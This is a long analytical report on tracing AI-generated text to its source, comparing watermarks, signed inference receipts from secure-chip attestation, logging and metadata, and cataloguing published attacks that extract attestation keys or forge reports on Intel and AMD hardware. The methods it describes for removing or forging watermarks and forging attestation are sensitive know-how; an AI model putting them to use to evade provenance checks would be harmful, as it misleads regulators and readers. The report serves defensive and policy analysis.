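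The Attested Inference Receipt covers only the CPU, so it does not solve this problem. One of Cyntrisec's test machines had an NVIDIA H100 with its protection features, but the receipt contained no evidence about it. Tsyrulnikov forbids providers to present such a receipt as proof that the GPU was in its protected mode, and leaves a format covering both the CPU and GPU to a later version. The Nitro machine on which the full check works has no GPU. A regulator could therefore not yet use the demonstration software to trace a large model's answer through all the hardware that produced it.

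A GPU such as the H100 can supply its own attestation by measuring its start-up code, firmware and settings and signing the result. Before any work begins, it also agrees on a secret key with the virtual machine to protect the traffic between them. Chantasantitam and colleagues add the GPU's attestation to the evidence that the Intel processor signs, so a checker would notice if it were missing. The shared key ties the computation to the GPU that the checker has verified. With this arrangement, the regulator has to trust NVIDIA as well as Intel.

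A provider can also attach an ordinary GPU to the CPU's TEE and block other programs from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

Their paper does not cover the connections between GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues likewise assume that the model fits in one GPU's memory, which rules out the largest models unless the provider compresses them heavily.

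### Laminator and PAL*M

Researchers had used a TEE to tie individual answers to a model before this kind of joint attestation existed. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposed "inference cards", short signed documents that link one output to one input and one model. The cards should prevent a provider from altering an answer or later denying that its model gave it. A regulator dealing with an uncooperative provider would want such a card, if it could obtain one.

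Laminator runs the model and a measuring script inside Intel SGX. The script hashes the model, the input and the output, and the chip signs these hashes. The measurement of the TEE covers the script and the software libraries it uses, so a provider can't secretly replace them. Other scripts attest how a provider trained a model or how accurate the model is on a test dataset. Each attestation contains the model's hash, so a checker can combine them to conclude, for example, that an answer came from a model with a certain accuracy on a certain test.

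Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on six small classifiers with between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters. The classifiers predicted people's income from census data, their age group from photographs, or whether a film review was positive. None generated text, and all ran without a GPU. For the four fastest models, the chip took longer to sign an attestation than the model took to compute its answer. The team therefore also tried attesting a signing key once at start-up and signing each answer with that key, as the Attested Inference Receipt does. This was much faster. They added no new security protocol, so Laminator is exactly as secure as the SGX attestation it relies on.

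Its successor, PAL*M, by an overlapping team, extends the idea to large generative models on Intel TDX and the H100. For a single answer, it hashes the prompt, the model, the answer and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. For a chat, it also hashes the conversation so far, since earlier messages influence each new answer. The software passes the processor these hashes and a value supplied by the requester, which guards against reuse of an old attestation, and the processor signs them all. It signs after the model has answered, whereas the attestation in Tsyrulnikov's receipts usually dates from start-up.

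A provider might still run the same prompt many times and attest only the answer it likes best. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the checker publish random numbers that expire after a set time and require providers to include them. The checker could also accept only attestations of whole chats, so that earlier attempts in the same conversation are on record.

The system can follow a model back to its training data too. This is difficult because the datasets don't fit into the TEE's memory, and the machine's owner could alter them on disk. Training software also tends to read the records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. The team instead turns each record, together with its position in the dataset, into a large number and multiplies these numbers:

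H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h is the function that turns it into a number, and q is a large prime. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the records can be read in a random order without changing H. But if the machine's owner supplied the wrong record for a position, H would change. A provider could use this to attest that it had fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset. A regulator could then connect the passage to that dataset through the model's hash.

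To test attestation of answers, the team used three open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini. They attested single answers to ten questions about short stories, and chats with a total of 50 questions. The scheme worked on commercially available hardware. It added a modest amount of time to chats but a large amount to single answers, mainly because the software had to hash the whole model for each one.

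The team also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches every possible run of a protocol for attacks. The analysis showed that, in the model, an attacker who controlled the network, the disk and the machine's main software could not learn the secret keys or get a checker to accept a forged report. Any report the checker accepted had to correctly identify the software that had loaded and contain hashes that matched the inputs the TEE had received.

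This is strong evidence that the sequence of messages is sound, but the team modeled the CPU and GPU as a single trusted unit and assumed that the attested software carries out each request correctly. They also excluded physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. They acknowledge that attackers can use side channels to extract keys, and a stolen attestation key would make the proof irrelevant.

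### Attested AI services

Several companies already sell access to AI models with attestation. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted, for example, protects an AMD or Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU. The customer runs a small program that checks the attestation before it sends a prompt. On AMD machines, this program sends a nonce, verifies the CPU's evidence itself and uses an NVIDIA service to check the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel's service verifies the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes. The program then encrypts the prompt with a key from the attestation evidence, so only the attested machine can read it.

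Cohere publishes the approved measurements and says that outsiders can rebuild the software from source. It also attaches an attestation certificate to every answer, which it says confirms the policy, the CPU, the GPU and the software. Cohere's description does not mention a hash of the answer or the weights, so the certificate appears to show what kind of machine produced an answer, but not the answer's text or the weights used.

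The computing company io.net comes closer to an inference receipt. Its guide *Don’t Trust, Verify* describes signing the text of every answer with a key that appears in the attestation report. The report contains a hash of the container, the software package that runs in the TEE, but the guide lists no separate hash of the weights. Unless the container includes the weights, a customer can verify the answer's text and the machine, but not which model produced the answer.

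Bednar found the same gap at Venice, which sends encrypted prompts through a chain of machines that check each other's attestations. The attested measurements did not cover the model weights or the software that runs them. The first machine also compiled its own code at start-up instead of running a fixed program with a known hash. Bednar concluded that the attestation proves less than the phrase "private inference" suggests, but is still better evidence than a company's promise.

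He also points to *Is private inference real yet?*, Andrew Miller's published results from daily tests of such services. In a snapshot from May 2026, only one of 22 entries passed every automatic check that applied to it, although many of the others failed because a server did not respond or a model was unavailable. On 5 May, a customer-side program requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI's service and got a Qwen model without notice. The program caught the swap by comparing the models' names, which is a weak safeguard because the provider's software can report any name. A model hash from reviewed software would be much harder to fake.

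These companies sell attestation mainly as a way to protect customers' data. Cohere invites customers to verify its machines "before you send any data", and io.net lists privacy guarantees. *OpenPcc* (2026) counts Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute among the early efforts to protect what users send to AI services. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* also advertises "private LLMs", but it goes a little further towards provenance by promising a "hardware receipt" with each answer, which auditors could inspect without reading the prompt.

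A customer who wants privacy has to check the machine before sending a prompt, but a regulator needs evidence that still exists months after the answer. A service designed for privacy may deliberately not keep that evidence. For example, io.net says it never stores prompts or answers. If the author of the 200-token passage had used its service, the only signed copy of the answer might be on the author's computer.

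## What remains of each mark after text is copied, edited or imitated?

Suppose a model did write the regulator's 200-token passage, leaving a watermark in the words and an inference receipt in the provider's files. The evidence each can still provide depends on what people did to the text before it appeared on the website. The calculations below use the green-list method with lists of equal size. The untouched passage has 160 green tokens, about the average in Kirchenbauer's experiments, which gives it a score of 8.5, above the threshold of 4.

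### Exact copying

Copying the whole text keeps every word, so a detector gets the same score on the website as in the chat window. Copying only part of the text weakens the evidence. If someone copies 50 of the 200 tokens and 40 of them are green, the score is 4.2.

A receipt matches only if every byte of the copy is the same as in the original. The hash covers all the bytes a computer uses to store the text, including ones that a reader never sees. For example, chat models often put asterisks around a word to make it bold, but the chat window displays bold type instead, so the pasted passage lacks the asterisks. A website may also replace straight quotation marks with curly ones or drop a line break. After any of these changes, the hashes no longer match, and comparing them doesn't show whether the texts differ by one comma or in every word.

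The regulator also has to know whom to ask for the receipt, since it isn't attached to the text. If the receipt holder kept the original answer, the regulator can verify that answer instead of the website's text, then compare the two by eye. The chip's signature doesn't cover this last step, but comparing them is easy when the words are the same.

### Light editing

In the simplest green-list method, each token's green list depends on the token before it, so replacing one token can affect two. If an editor replaces 20 scattered tokens, at worst 40 tokens return to even odds of being green. The passage would then have about 148 green tokens and a score of 6.8, which is still strong evidence.

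If the lists depended on the four preceding tokens, as SynthID-Text's scores do, the same 20 replacements could affect 100 tokens. That would leave about 130 green tokens and a score of 4.2, barely over the threshold. OpenAI's watermark seems fragile too. Rijo reports that its detection rate drops from about 80 percent to 17 percent after 25 percent of the words change.

The receipt no longer matches the edited passage, so it is useless here without the original answer. Someone with both the receipt and the original can show the regulator exactly which 20 tokens differ, which a watermark detector cannot do.

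### Full rewriting

A person who rewrites a whole passage replaces most of the word choices that make up the watermark, but some of it may survive. Puccetti's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study for the European Commission, cites a finding by Kirchenbauer's team that paraphrases often keep stretches of text long enough to carry the watermark.

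Anthropic lists paraphrasing and translation among the reasons text from Claude may have no detectable mark. Claude's own translations carry its watermark, but if another program translates Claude's text, that program chooses the new words. If that program has its own watermark, a detector may well lead the regulator to the last model that handled the text, which may not be the one that composed it.

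The regulator can still use the receipt and the original answer to establish that a model produced a text with much the same content. It is then a matter of judgement whether the website's version derives from that text, as in a plagiarism dispute, since both could draw on a common source.

### Mixing with human text

Suppose a journalist puts the untouched passage into an article with 800 tokens of her own. About 400 of her tokens will be green by chance, so the article has 560 green tokens out of 1,000 and a score of 3.8. That is below the threshold, although the passage alone would still score 8.5. A detector can test each part separately, but every additional test adds a chance of a false positive, so the threshold has to rise.

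A positive watermark test on the article would show that some of its words probably came from the model, but not who wrote the rest. Someone with the receipt and the original answer can show which of the article's sentences match that answer word for word, but the other sentences could be the journalist's or another model's.

Published text goes through changes like these, so Phan and colleagues regard a detector's results on untouched output as an upper limit on how well it will work in practice.

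### Searching the provider's logs

A provider can get around the receipt's weakness by searching its stored answers, an approach Aaronson considered. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this search as a remedy for paraphrasing. The provider's software compares a suspicious text with the stored answers and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. It can compare meanings as well as words, so it tolerates rewording better than a watermark does.

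In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) treat a complete log as the ideal for judging watermarks. In their view, a good watermark detector gives the same answers as the log would, without anyone having to keep the log.

Providers may not want to keep a searchable log of their models' outputs. Stored conversations can leak, and they create duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Services such as ChatGPT Enterprise offer customers zero data retention, which leaves no stored text to search. To let the public check texts for themselves, a provider would have to share the whole log and update it constantly.

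Matching also becomes less reliable the more a text differs from the original. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports that five rounds of paraphrasing can cut the accuracy of log matching by 75 percent, but that it is unclear whether the final texts still meant the same thing. If they didn't, some of the failures to match may have been correct.

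A user can also get human-written text into a log by having the model repeat it. Song and Shahabi give the example of a page of *The Hobbit*, which would then appear in the log as the model's output. They argue that a sound attribution rule must reject such entries, for instance by checking whether the prompt made the answer almost certain. An inference receipt has the same problem, because a genuine receipt could be attached to a text that a person wrote.

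Receipts could make such a log more trustworthy but can't replace it, because they contain only hashes, which can't be used to search for text with a similar meaning. A provider that wants to find an answer after someone has edited it must therefore also keep the text, so the privacy problem remains.

### Signed metadata in documents

A provider or publisher can instead use Content Credentials, which Puccetti considers best suited to structured formats such as PDFs, Word files and web pages. But text copied from the file, or extracted by software from a photo of the page, no longer carries the signed record.

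Guidance from C2PA, the body behind the standard, allows a signed record to be stored in a separate repository when a format such as plain text can't hold it. A reader then needs a way to find the right record from the text, as with a receipt.

Some metadata can travel with pasted text. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard defines three ways to embed a signed record in text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a page in a public software library. Two use a web page's code or a labelled block such as a comment. The third writes the record in invisible characters, which the library's developers say persist through copying and pasting. This works only if every program that handles the text preserves those characters.

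According to a January 2026 document published by the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the common standard for characters on computers, this method uses valid characters in a way that the standard forbids. Puccetti calls such methods early-stage and says the characters are easy to remove. Even if they survive, correcting a typo makes the signature check fail.

### The European Commission's study

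The European Commission ordered three studies of marking techniques, covering text, audio, and images and video, to inform its code of practice. It published them on 8 May 2026, a month before the code (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026). Giovanni Puccetti, of Italy's National Research Council, wrote the text study.

Puccetti sorts the techniques into five families: watermarking, metadata, logging, detection of AI writing from its typical traits, and structural marking. Structural marking builds a pattern into the model's weights, so it works for models that anyone can download. The table gives the study's ratings for how well each technique survives editing and whether outsiders can learn a mark well enough to reproduce it.

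| Family | Editing needed to weaken it | Can outsiders learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | A moderate share of the words | Partly, with considerable expertise |
| Structural marking | A moderate share of the words | Yes, from a large collection of texts |
| Metadata | Any change | No, unless secret information leaks |
| Logging | A large share, but less than half | Partly, with considerable expertise |
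| AI-text detection | A moderate share of the words | Yes, from a large collection of texts |

These ratings contribute to two of the study's five criteria. Robustness covers resistance to editing and how thoroughly researchers have tested a technique. Reliability covers resistance to forgery and whether the technique works equally well on different kinds of text, such as news and computer code. The other criteria are effectiveness at telling AI text from human text, accessibility to ordinary users, and interoperability, meaning one checking system could handle every provider's marks. Puccetti concludes that interoperability requires agreements among providers and with the authorities.

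The ratings are Puccetti's own judgements of published research, and some depend heavily on assumptions. For example, metadata gets the top rating for effectiveness because Puccetti assumes the record is still attached to the text, but a pasted passage has usually lost its record.

No family of marks meets every requirement. The study finds that marks which survive editing can be forged, and that unforgeable marks are easy to remove. It recommends combining watermarks with signed metadata for most uses, but acknowledges that someone could still remove the metadata and change the text's meaning while the watermark survives.

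### Why robust marks can be forged

Suppose the passage says that certain tablets are safe for children, and someone changes "safe" to "unsafe". In the simplest green-list method, this affects two tokens out of 200, so a detector still finds the watermark. The model did choose nearly all the words, but the provider now appears responsible for a claim its model never made. A detector that rejected the altered passage over one changed word would also reject the passage after a harmless correction.

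Puccetti says the conflict arises because human edits make a text more human-like. This explains why edits weaken a mark, but not why a surviving mark can mislead. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) give a clearer reason in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. A robust detector has to accept texts close to the model's output, whereas an ordinary digital signature has to reject everything except the exact original, and no detector can do both for the same altered text.

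Forgers may also want to mark text that the model never wrote in any form. Puccetti cites research in which outsiders learned enough about a watermark from a provider's output to forge it. A detector can prevent this and still be robust to edits, because it can accept texts close to a real answer and reject those far from every real answer. Lin and colleagues call this property unforgeability and prove that a watermark can have it while surviving some edits.

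The scheme divides an answer into blocks. For each block, the server computes a hash that lets a detector tell whether another text is close to the original. The server signs this hash and hides the hash and signature in the wording of the next block. The detector extracts them and checks whether the preceding block is close enough to the one the server signed. A version of the scheme can also recover the original wording, so the regulator would see that the text had said "safe" before it was changed to "unsafe".

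The scheme is still theoretical. Its guarantee covers substitutions, where one symbol replaces another, but not inserted or deleted words, which shift everything after them out of line with the blocks. The scheme also needs a model with plenty of freedom in its word choices. Ordinary editors often insert and delete words, so the trade-off Puccetti describes is still a fair account of the marks now in use.

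### Can someone always remove a watermark?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes strong watermarks from weak ones. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as replacing a limited number of words. A strong one would survive any attack by someone with limited computing power, unless the attack made the text significantly worse. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

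The attack assumes that the attacker can judge how well a text answers the original prompt. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can turn any good answer into practically any other, a property researchers call "mixing".

The proof relies on marked texts making up only a small share of all good answers, since otherwise a detector would flag too much unmarked text. An attacker who moves randomly from one good answer to another for long enough will therefore almost certainly reach an unmarked one. The attacker doesn't need the watermark key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the text. However, the final text may not mean the same as the first, so the attack suits a student who needs any good essay more than someone who has to publish a particular statement.

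Zhang and colleagues also tested their attack on three text watermarks and removed all of them with little loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4. They expected the first assumption to become easier to meet as models improved.

In the main reply, *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions. To test mixing, they altered texts hundreds of times and asked a language model which of two starting texts each result had come from. If the texts had mixed fully, the model could only have guessed. It answered correctly in 98.8 percent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models solved the rest. The team also compared automatic judges of quality with human reviewers on 795 altered texts, and the best automatic judge scored only 77 percent. Attacks removed the watermark in 26 percent of cases on average, or about 10 percent once the team counted only texts whose quality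 human reviewers considered intact.

These results show that the assumptions were unrealistic with the tools the team used, but they don't refute the proof. A text can also remain recognisable long after it has lost its watermark, so the first test is better evidence about mixing than about detection. The quality judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and much better ones now exist, so the 10 percent figure could be too low for an attacker today.

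*Disappearing Ink* (2025) raises a narrower objection, arguing that an attacker who alters computer code often has no efficient way to check whether it still does what the prompt asked, because it is hard to write tests from a plain-language description. It also argues that many code watermarks fail for other reasons, so the objection is a weak defence of them.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) treats a mark as a string of hidden bits and considers changes that affect each bit independently. Once these changes have effectively randomised more than half of the bits, no detector can recognise the mark without also flagging unmarked text.

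Developers were offering watermark removal tools in August 2026, but SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that nobody had verified their claims. Zhang and colleagues say a weak watermark can still help keep AI text out of training data and make it less convenient to cheat on assignments.

### Who is harmed when a mark misleads

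If a detector reports a watermark in text that a person wrote, the writer is the first to be harmed. A student, for example, may be accused of cheating and be unable to examine the secret key the detector used. If someone forged the watermark on harmful text, the model's provider is harmed too.

The usual false positive rate may understate the danger to honest writers, because it assumes that marked text hasn't influenced their writing. Lin and colleagues point out that people now read a lot of AI output and may pick up some of its patterns. The assumption is even less safe for someone who reads a model's answer and then writes her own version.

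When marked text passes as human, it can be used for the misinformation, automated phishing and academic cheating that Zhang and colleagues mention. The victims are readers, targets of fraud, and schools. Many of them never learn that a detector missed anything, so they can't complain as a wrongly accused student can.

A stricter threshold protects writers but disadvantages these other people. Phan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a million documents, of which 1,000 are marked. A detector that catches 90 percent of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would flag 900 marked documents and 999 unmarked ones, so more than half of the documents it flagged would be unmarked. They therefore recommend different standards of evidence for different uses. An error rate acceptable for an internal warning may be far too high for a label on someone's article, let alone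 for a legal finding about who wrote it.

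## How have the secure chips behind attestation been broken?

To forge an inference receipt, someone needs a signature that appears to come from a genuine chip. Researchers extracted the attestation keys that make these signatures from Intel's SGX in 2018 and from the first generation of AMD's protected virtual machines in 2019. In 2025, they extracted one from a fully updated Intel server, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

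### Leaked data and forged reports

Many attacks on TEEs expose data but leave attestation intact. TDXRay (2026), by researchers at UC San Diego, Google and the German research centre CISPA, reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a language model running inside Intel TDX. This is a serious failure for a service that promises privacy, but the attacker still can't sign with the chip's attestation key, and so can't produce a valid report for work that never ran in a TEE.

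A thief with a copy of the attestation key can write any measurements into a report and sign it on an unprotected computer. The signature passes the same checks as a genuine one.

An attacker can also get a false report without stealing the key, by interfering with the machine so that the chip signs the wrong measurements. The BadRAM attack did this to SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to Intel TDX, in 2024.

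The key used to sign inference receipts is kept inside the TEE, so an attack that only leaks data could expose it. Anyone who obtained this key could sign receipts for answers the model never gave and attach a genuine attestation report to them. The forger would be limited to the software and machine named in that report, whereas a stolen attestation key can be used to forge reports for any software.

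### The record since 2018

The table lists the main public cases up to November 2026. "Host control" means administrator rights over the machine's main software, which its owner always has.

| Date and attack | Product | Access needed | Loss | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018, Foreshadow | Intel SGX | Software on the same machine | Protected data and attestation keys | Processor updates |
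| June 2020, SGAxe | Intel SGX | Software on the same machine | Attestation keys | Processor updates |
| August 2022, ÆPIC Leak | Intel SGX | Host control | Protected data and attestation keys | Processor and software updates |
| November 2023, CacheWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control | Integrity of protected machines | Processor updates |
| October 2024, TDXdown | Intel TDX | Host control | Clues to secret keys in protected programs | Update to the TDX software |
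| December 2024, BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access | Protected data and trustworthy reports | Firmware updates |
| September 2025, Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Protected data and its integrity | Out of scope |
| September 2025, WireTap | Intel SGX | Physical | Attestation keys | Out of scope |
| October 2025, RMPocalypse | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control | Integrity of protected memory | Firmware updates |
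| October 2025, TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical and host control | Attestation keys on Intel, other signing keys on AMD | Out of scope |
| May 2026, BadFuse | AMD SEV-SNP, first generation | Host control | Root secret behind the attestation keys | No action |
| September 2026, DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical and host control | Integrity, and trustworthy reports on TDX | Coordinated disclosure |
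| September 2026, Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control | Protected data and trustworthy reports | Notified before publication |
| November 2026, Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control | Protected data | Assigned a vulnerability number |

Most of the early attacks, and some recent ones, used flaws that Intel and AMD could correct with an update. RMPocalypse, one of the recent attacks, affected three generations of AMD server chips, from Zen 3 to Zen 5. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists the firmware to install for each generation.

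AMD also changed its design after the 2019 break. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that the attestation key had been the same for every firmware version. An attacker could install outdated firmware on the server, steal the key through an old flaw and then sign reports stating that the server ran the newest firmware. In SEV-SNP, AMD made the key depend on the firmware version, so a key stolen from old firmware should be useless for signing a report about new firmware.

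### Battering RAM and WireTap

A TEE's encrypted data is stored on memory modules that anyone with access to the board can unplug. In 2025, two research groups used interposers, small circuit boards that fit between the processor and a memory module, to attack servers.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built a device for less than 50 euros and used it to extract protected data from Intel and AMD servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that their attack, Battering RAM, could also let an attacker corrupt protected memory or restore its old contents. It worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory. KU Leuven says that the attack leaves no trace and that a data centre's maintenance staff are among those who could carry it out.

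WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, became public on the same day. It also needed DDR4 memory, and it extracted attestation keys from Intel SGX. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a hacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took less than 45 minutes. The team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on TEEs for confidentiality, and received the secret that the network's machines share.

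For four weeks, owners of newer servers could still believe they were safe, because current Intel and AMD servers use DDR5 memory and no attack had yet broken Intel TDX.

### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues, the WireTap researchers, published *TEE.fail* on 28 October 2025. *TEE.fail* describes a DDR5 interposer that a hobbyist could assemble from second-hand parts for under $1,000, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier study had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000.

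The team's main result was extracting the key that an Intel server uses to certify its own attestation keys. With it, the team could create new attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. The server was fully updated, and Intel's checks gave it the status "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. *Physical integrity* reports that the team then forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements and that it passed at the same level, so a regulator who accepted only reports with Intel's highest rating would have accepted it.

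*Physical integrity* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts it at three. The news report also notes that the attacker must compromise the core of the operating system. This makes the attack harder for an intruder, but a machine's owner already controls the operating system.

The GPU result matters most for large language models. The team took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer and presented it as its own, without breaking NVIDIA's chip. NVIDIA's protection relies on the CPU's TEE, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains, so a checker should notice the borrowed attestation. But the team could now forge the CPU's part of the evidence. It ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, that passed NVIDIA's check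 without any TEE protection. Both used dstack, a software kit from Phala, the company that advertises a hardware receipt with every AI answer.

A receipt for the regulator's 200-token passage could be false in the same way. The evidence would identify one model running on a protected GPU, even though another model or a person had written the text.

AMD's chips held up somewhat better. On a Zen 5 server, the team extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report extracting the chip's attestation key. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX, unlike AMD's design, keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. This difference matters less for receipts, because the key that signs the answers would also be in the virtual machine's memory.

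The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

### The attacks of 2026

BadFuse defeated AMD's redesign on EPYC Milan, the first generation of SEV-SNP chips. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from which a Milan chip derives its attestation keys for all firmware versions, which lets an attacker forge reports for any version. They needed control of the host, including the ability to install old firmware, but did not need physical access to the chip.

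The first step in the attack uses a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, and AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls it a legacy attack that modern firmware prevents. AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act on the second step, extracting the secret, because that step depended on the first. This reasoning covers an outsider attacking an updated machine, but not the owner of a Milan server, who can go back to old firmware, extract the secret, and then issue reports that claim the current version. A regulator who insists on current firmware would not catch this deception.

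Mior (September 2026) also needs no physical access and again targets SEV-SNP. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs a host's virtual machines) can read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. AMD designed SEV-SNP to resist this very attacker, so the attack can't be dismissed as out of scope.

Mior and Skyfall are both software attacks on AMD chips, and The Hacker News covered them together in November in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Both expose data from protected machines, but only Mior yields forged reports. *SKYFALL* lists what its attack can recover, including the state of protected virtual machines and parts of the processor's internal code. For the regulator, Skyfall is a danger mainly if the exposed data includes a key for signing receipts.

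The interposers used in earlier DDR5 attacks were bulky, could only observe memory traffic, and forced the server to run its memory more slowly, which someone might have noticed. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a compact interposer that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. It can make a protected machine keep using outdated data undetected. On Intel TDX, the team used this to switch a protected machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. A checker is supposed to reject any TEE in debug mode, but it reads the mode from the report, so a forged report can hide it.

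Two other findings threaten receipts less. In March, Mark Ermolov announced the extraction of a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices, but did not show the same for a server chip. In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the encrypted connections that customers open to a TEE. An attacker can divert such a connection so the customer checks a genuine machine and then sends data to a compromised one. The flaw affects Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages, among others. This harms privacy, but a regulator who checks a signed receipt months later does not depend on that connection.

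### What Intel and AMD say they protect against

The threat model for TDX and SEV-SNP, meaning the set of attackers they are meant to resist, includes an administrator with full control of the host's software but not someone who attaches equipment to the board. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel accepts that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD took the same position and announced no plans for a fix.

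Chuang and colleagues cite technical papers from 2020 to 2022 in which Intel and AMD already said that their server TEEs do not fully protect against physical access. The companies may still fix an attack that is "out of scope", but they don't promise customers a repair. AMD issued firmware updates in December 2025 for another physical attack, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that attack outside the threat model. Intel told the researchers that no update can change how existing processors encrypt their memory, so TEE.fail can't be repaired on those processors.

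Schneier, a writer on computer security, rejects the vendors' position and argues that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. Rob Stubbs, a reader of his post, replied that a processor can hardly protect a whole system against physical threats, and that this takes tamper-resistant casings like those of hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which banks and others keep their most valuable keys. Stubbs is right about the engineering, but Schneier also has a point, because customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the machine, who can always open the case.

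According to Chuang and colleagues, the problem is that vendors designed server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Their examples are blockchain networks in which anyone can add a machine. An AI provider under investigation is in much the same position as the operators of those machines.

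### When the suspect owns the machine

If the provider in the regulator's case runs its model on its own servers, it has the physical access and host control that TEE.fail needs. It can also easily afford the thousand dollars the attack costs. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope because they assume the operator protects the hardware. Here the operator is the provider, and the regulator wants proof that doesn't depend on trusting it.

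A provider that wants to deny writing the passage can say that it has no receipt, which is easier than forgery. Forgery becomes attractive when the provider has to make a positive claim, such as that an unmarked text from autumn 2026 came from an older system that did not yet have to mark its output. With a forged attestation report and the hash of an older model, the provider could support that claim with a signature that chains to Intel's root certificate.

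The provider can also be the victim of a forgery. TEE.fail reports that the key stolen in its attack can sign forged data on any CPU. An outsider with one Intel server could therefore sign a report containing the measurements of the provider's software, and use it to support a receipt for a harmful text that the outsider wrote. The signatures would be valid, so the regulator would have to know which chips belong to the provider to recognise the fraud.

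Such schemes are risky because engineers would have to build the false record and keep quiet about it, and the record would have to match billing data, network logs and whatever the customer kept. But any investigation into a company's files ordinarily has these safeguards, and the chip was meant to give the regulator a stronger one.

### What makes the attacks harder

The risk of a physical attack is much lower if the provider rents its machines from an independent cloud company. The provider then has no physical access to them, and the cloud company, which does, has little reason to falsify another firm's records. *Physical integrity* describes the defences at a Google data centre, which include armed guards, biometric access control and six layers of physical security. An intruder would need to bring in the equipment, attach it to a running server and come back for the data, and several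 people would probably know about it.

Third-party hosting also helps against software attacks such as Mior, because a customer who rents a virtual machine does not control the hypervisor underneath. But a customer who rents the whole physical server may well control it, and some hosting companies offer Intel TDX on such servers.

Vendors have released patches for flaws in their chips, and a checker can often see whether a machine has them. In 2025, AMD fixed a flaw in how its chips verify their own updates and told customers that the attestation report would show whether a machine had the fix. A regulator can refuse reports from machines without it. This works against ordinary software flaws, but not against BadFuse or a stolen Intel key.

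*Physical integrity* quotes a more modest case for the technology from Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware attestation at Google until 2025 and considers it a mistake to treat the host as an enemy. Glaze argues that no security layer has ever been perfect, and that the real use of confidential computing is to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over its customers' data. This is a sensible aim for privacy, but it offers little to a regulator worried that the host itself might cheat.

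### Proving where a chip is

The benefit of third-party hosting depends on knowing that the machine is in the cloud company's building, which an ordinary TDX report doesn't show. *Physical integrity* points out that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone can run it on a server in a basement and get an attestation that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro add a signature from the operator, but they tie the checker to the company's own system.

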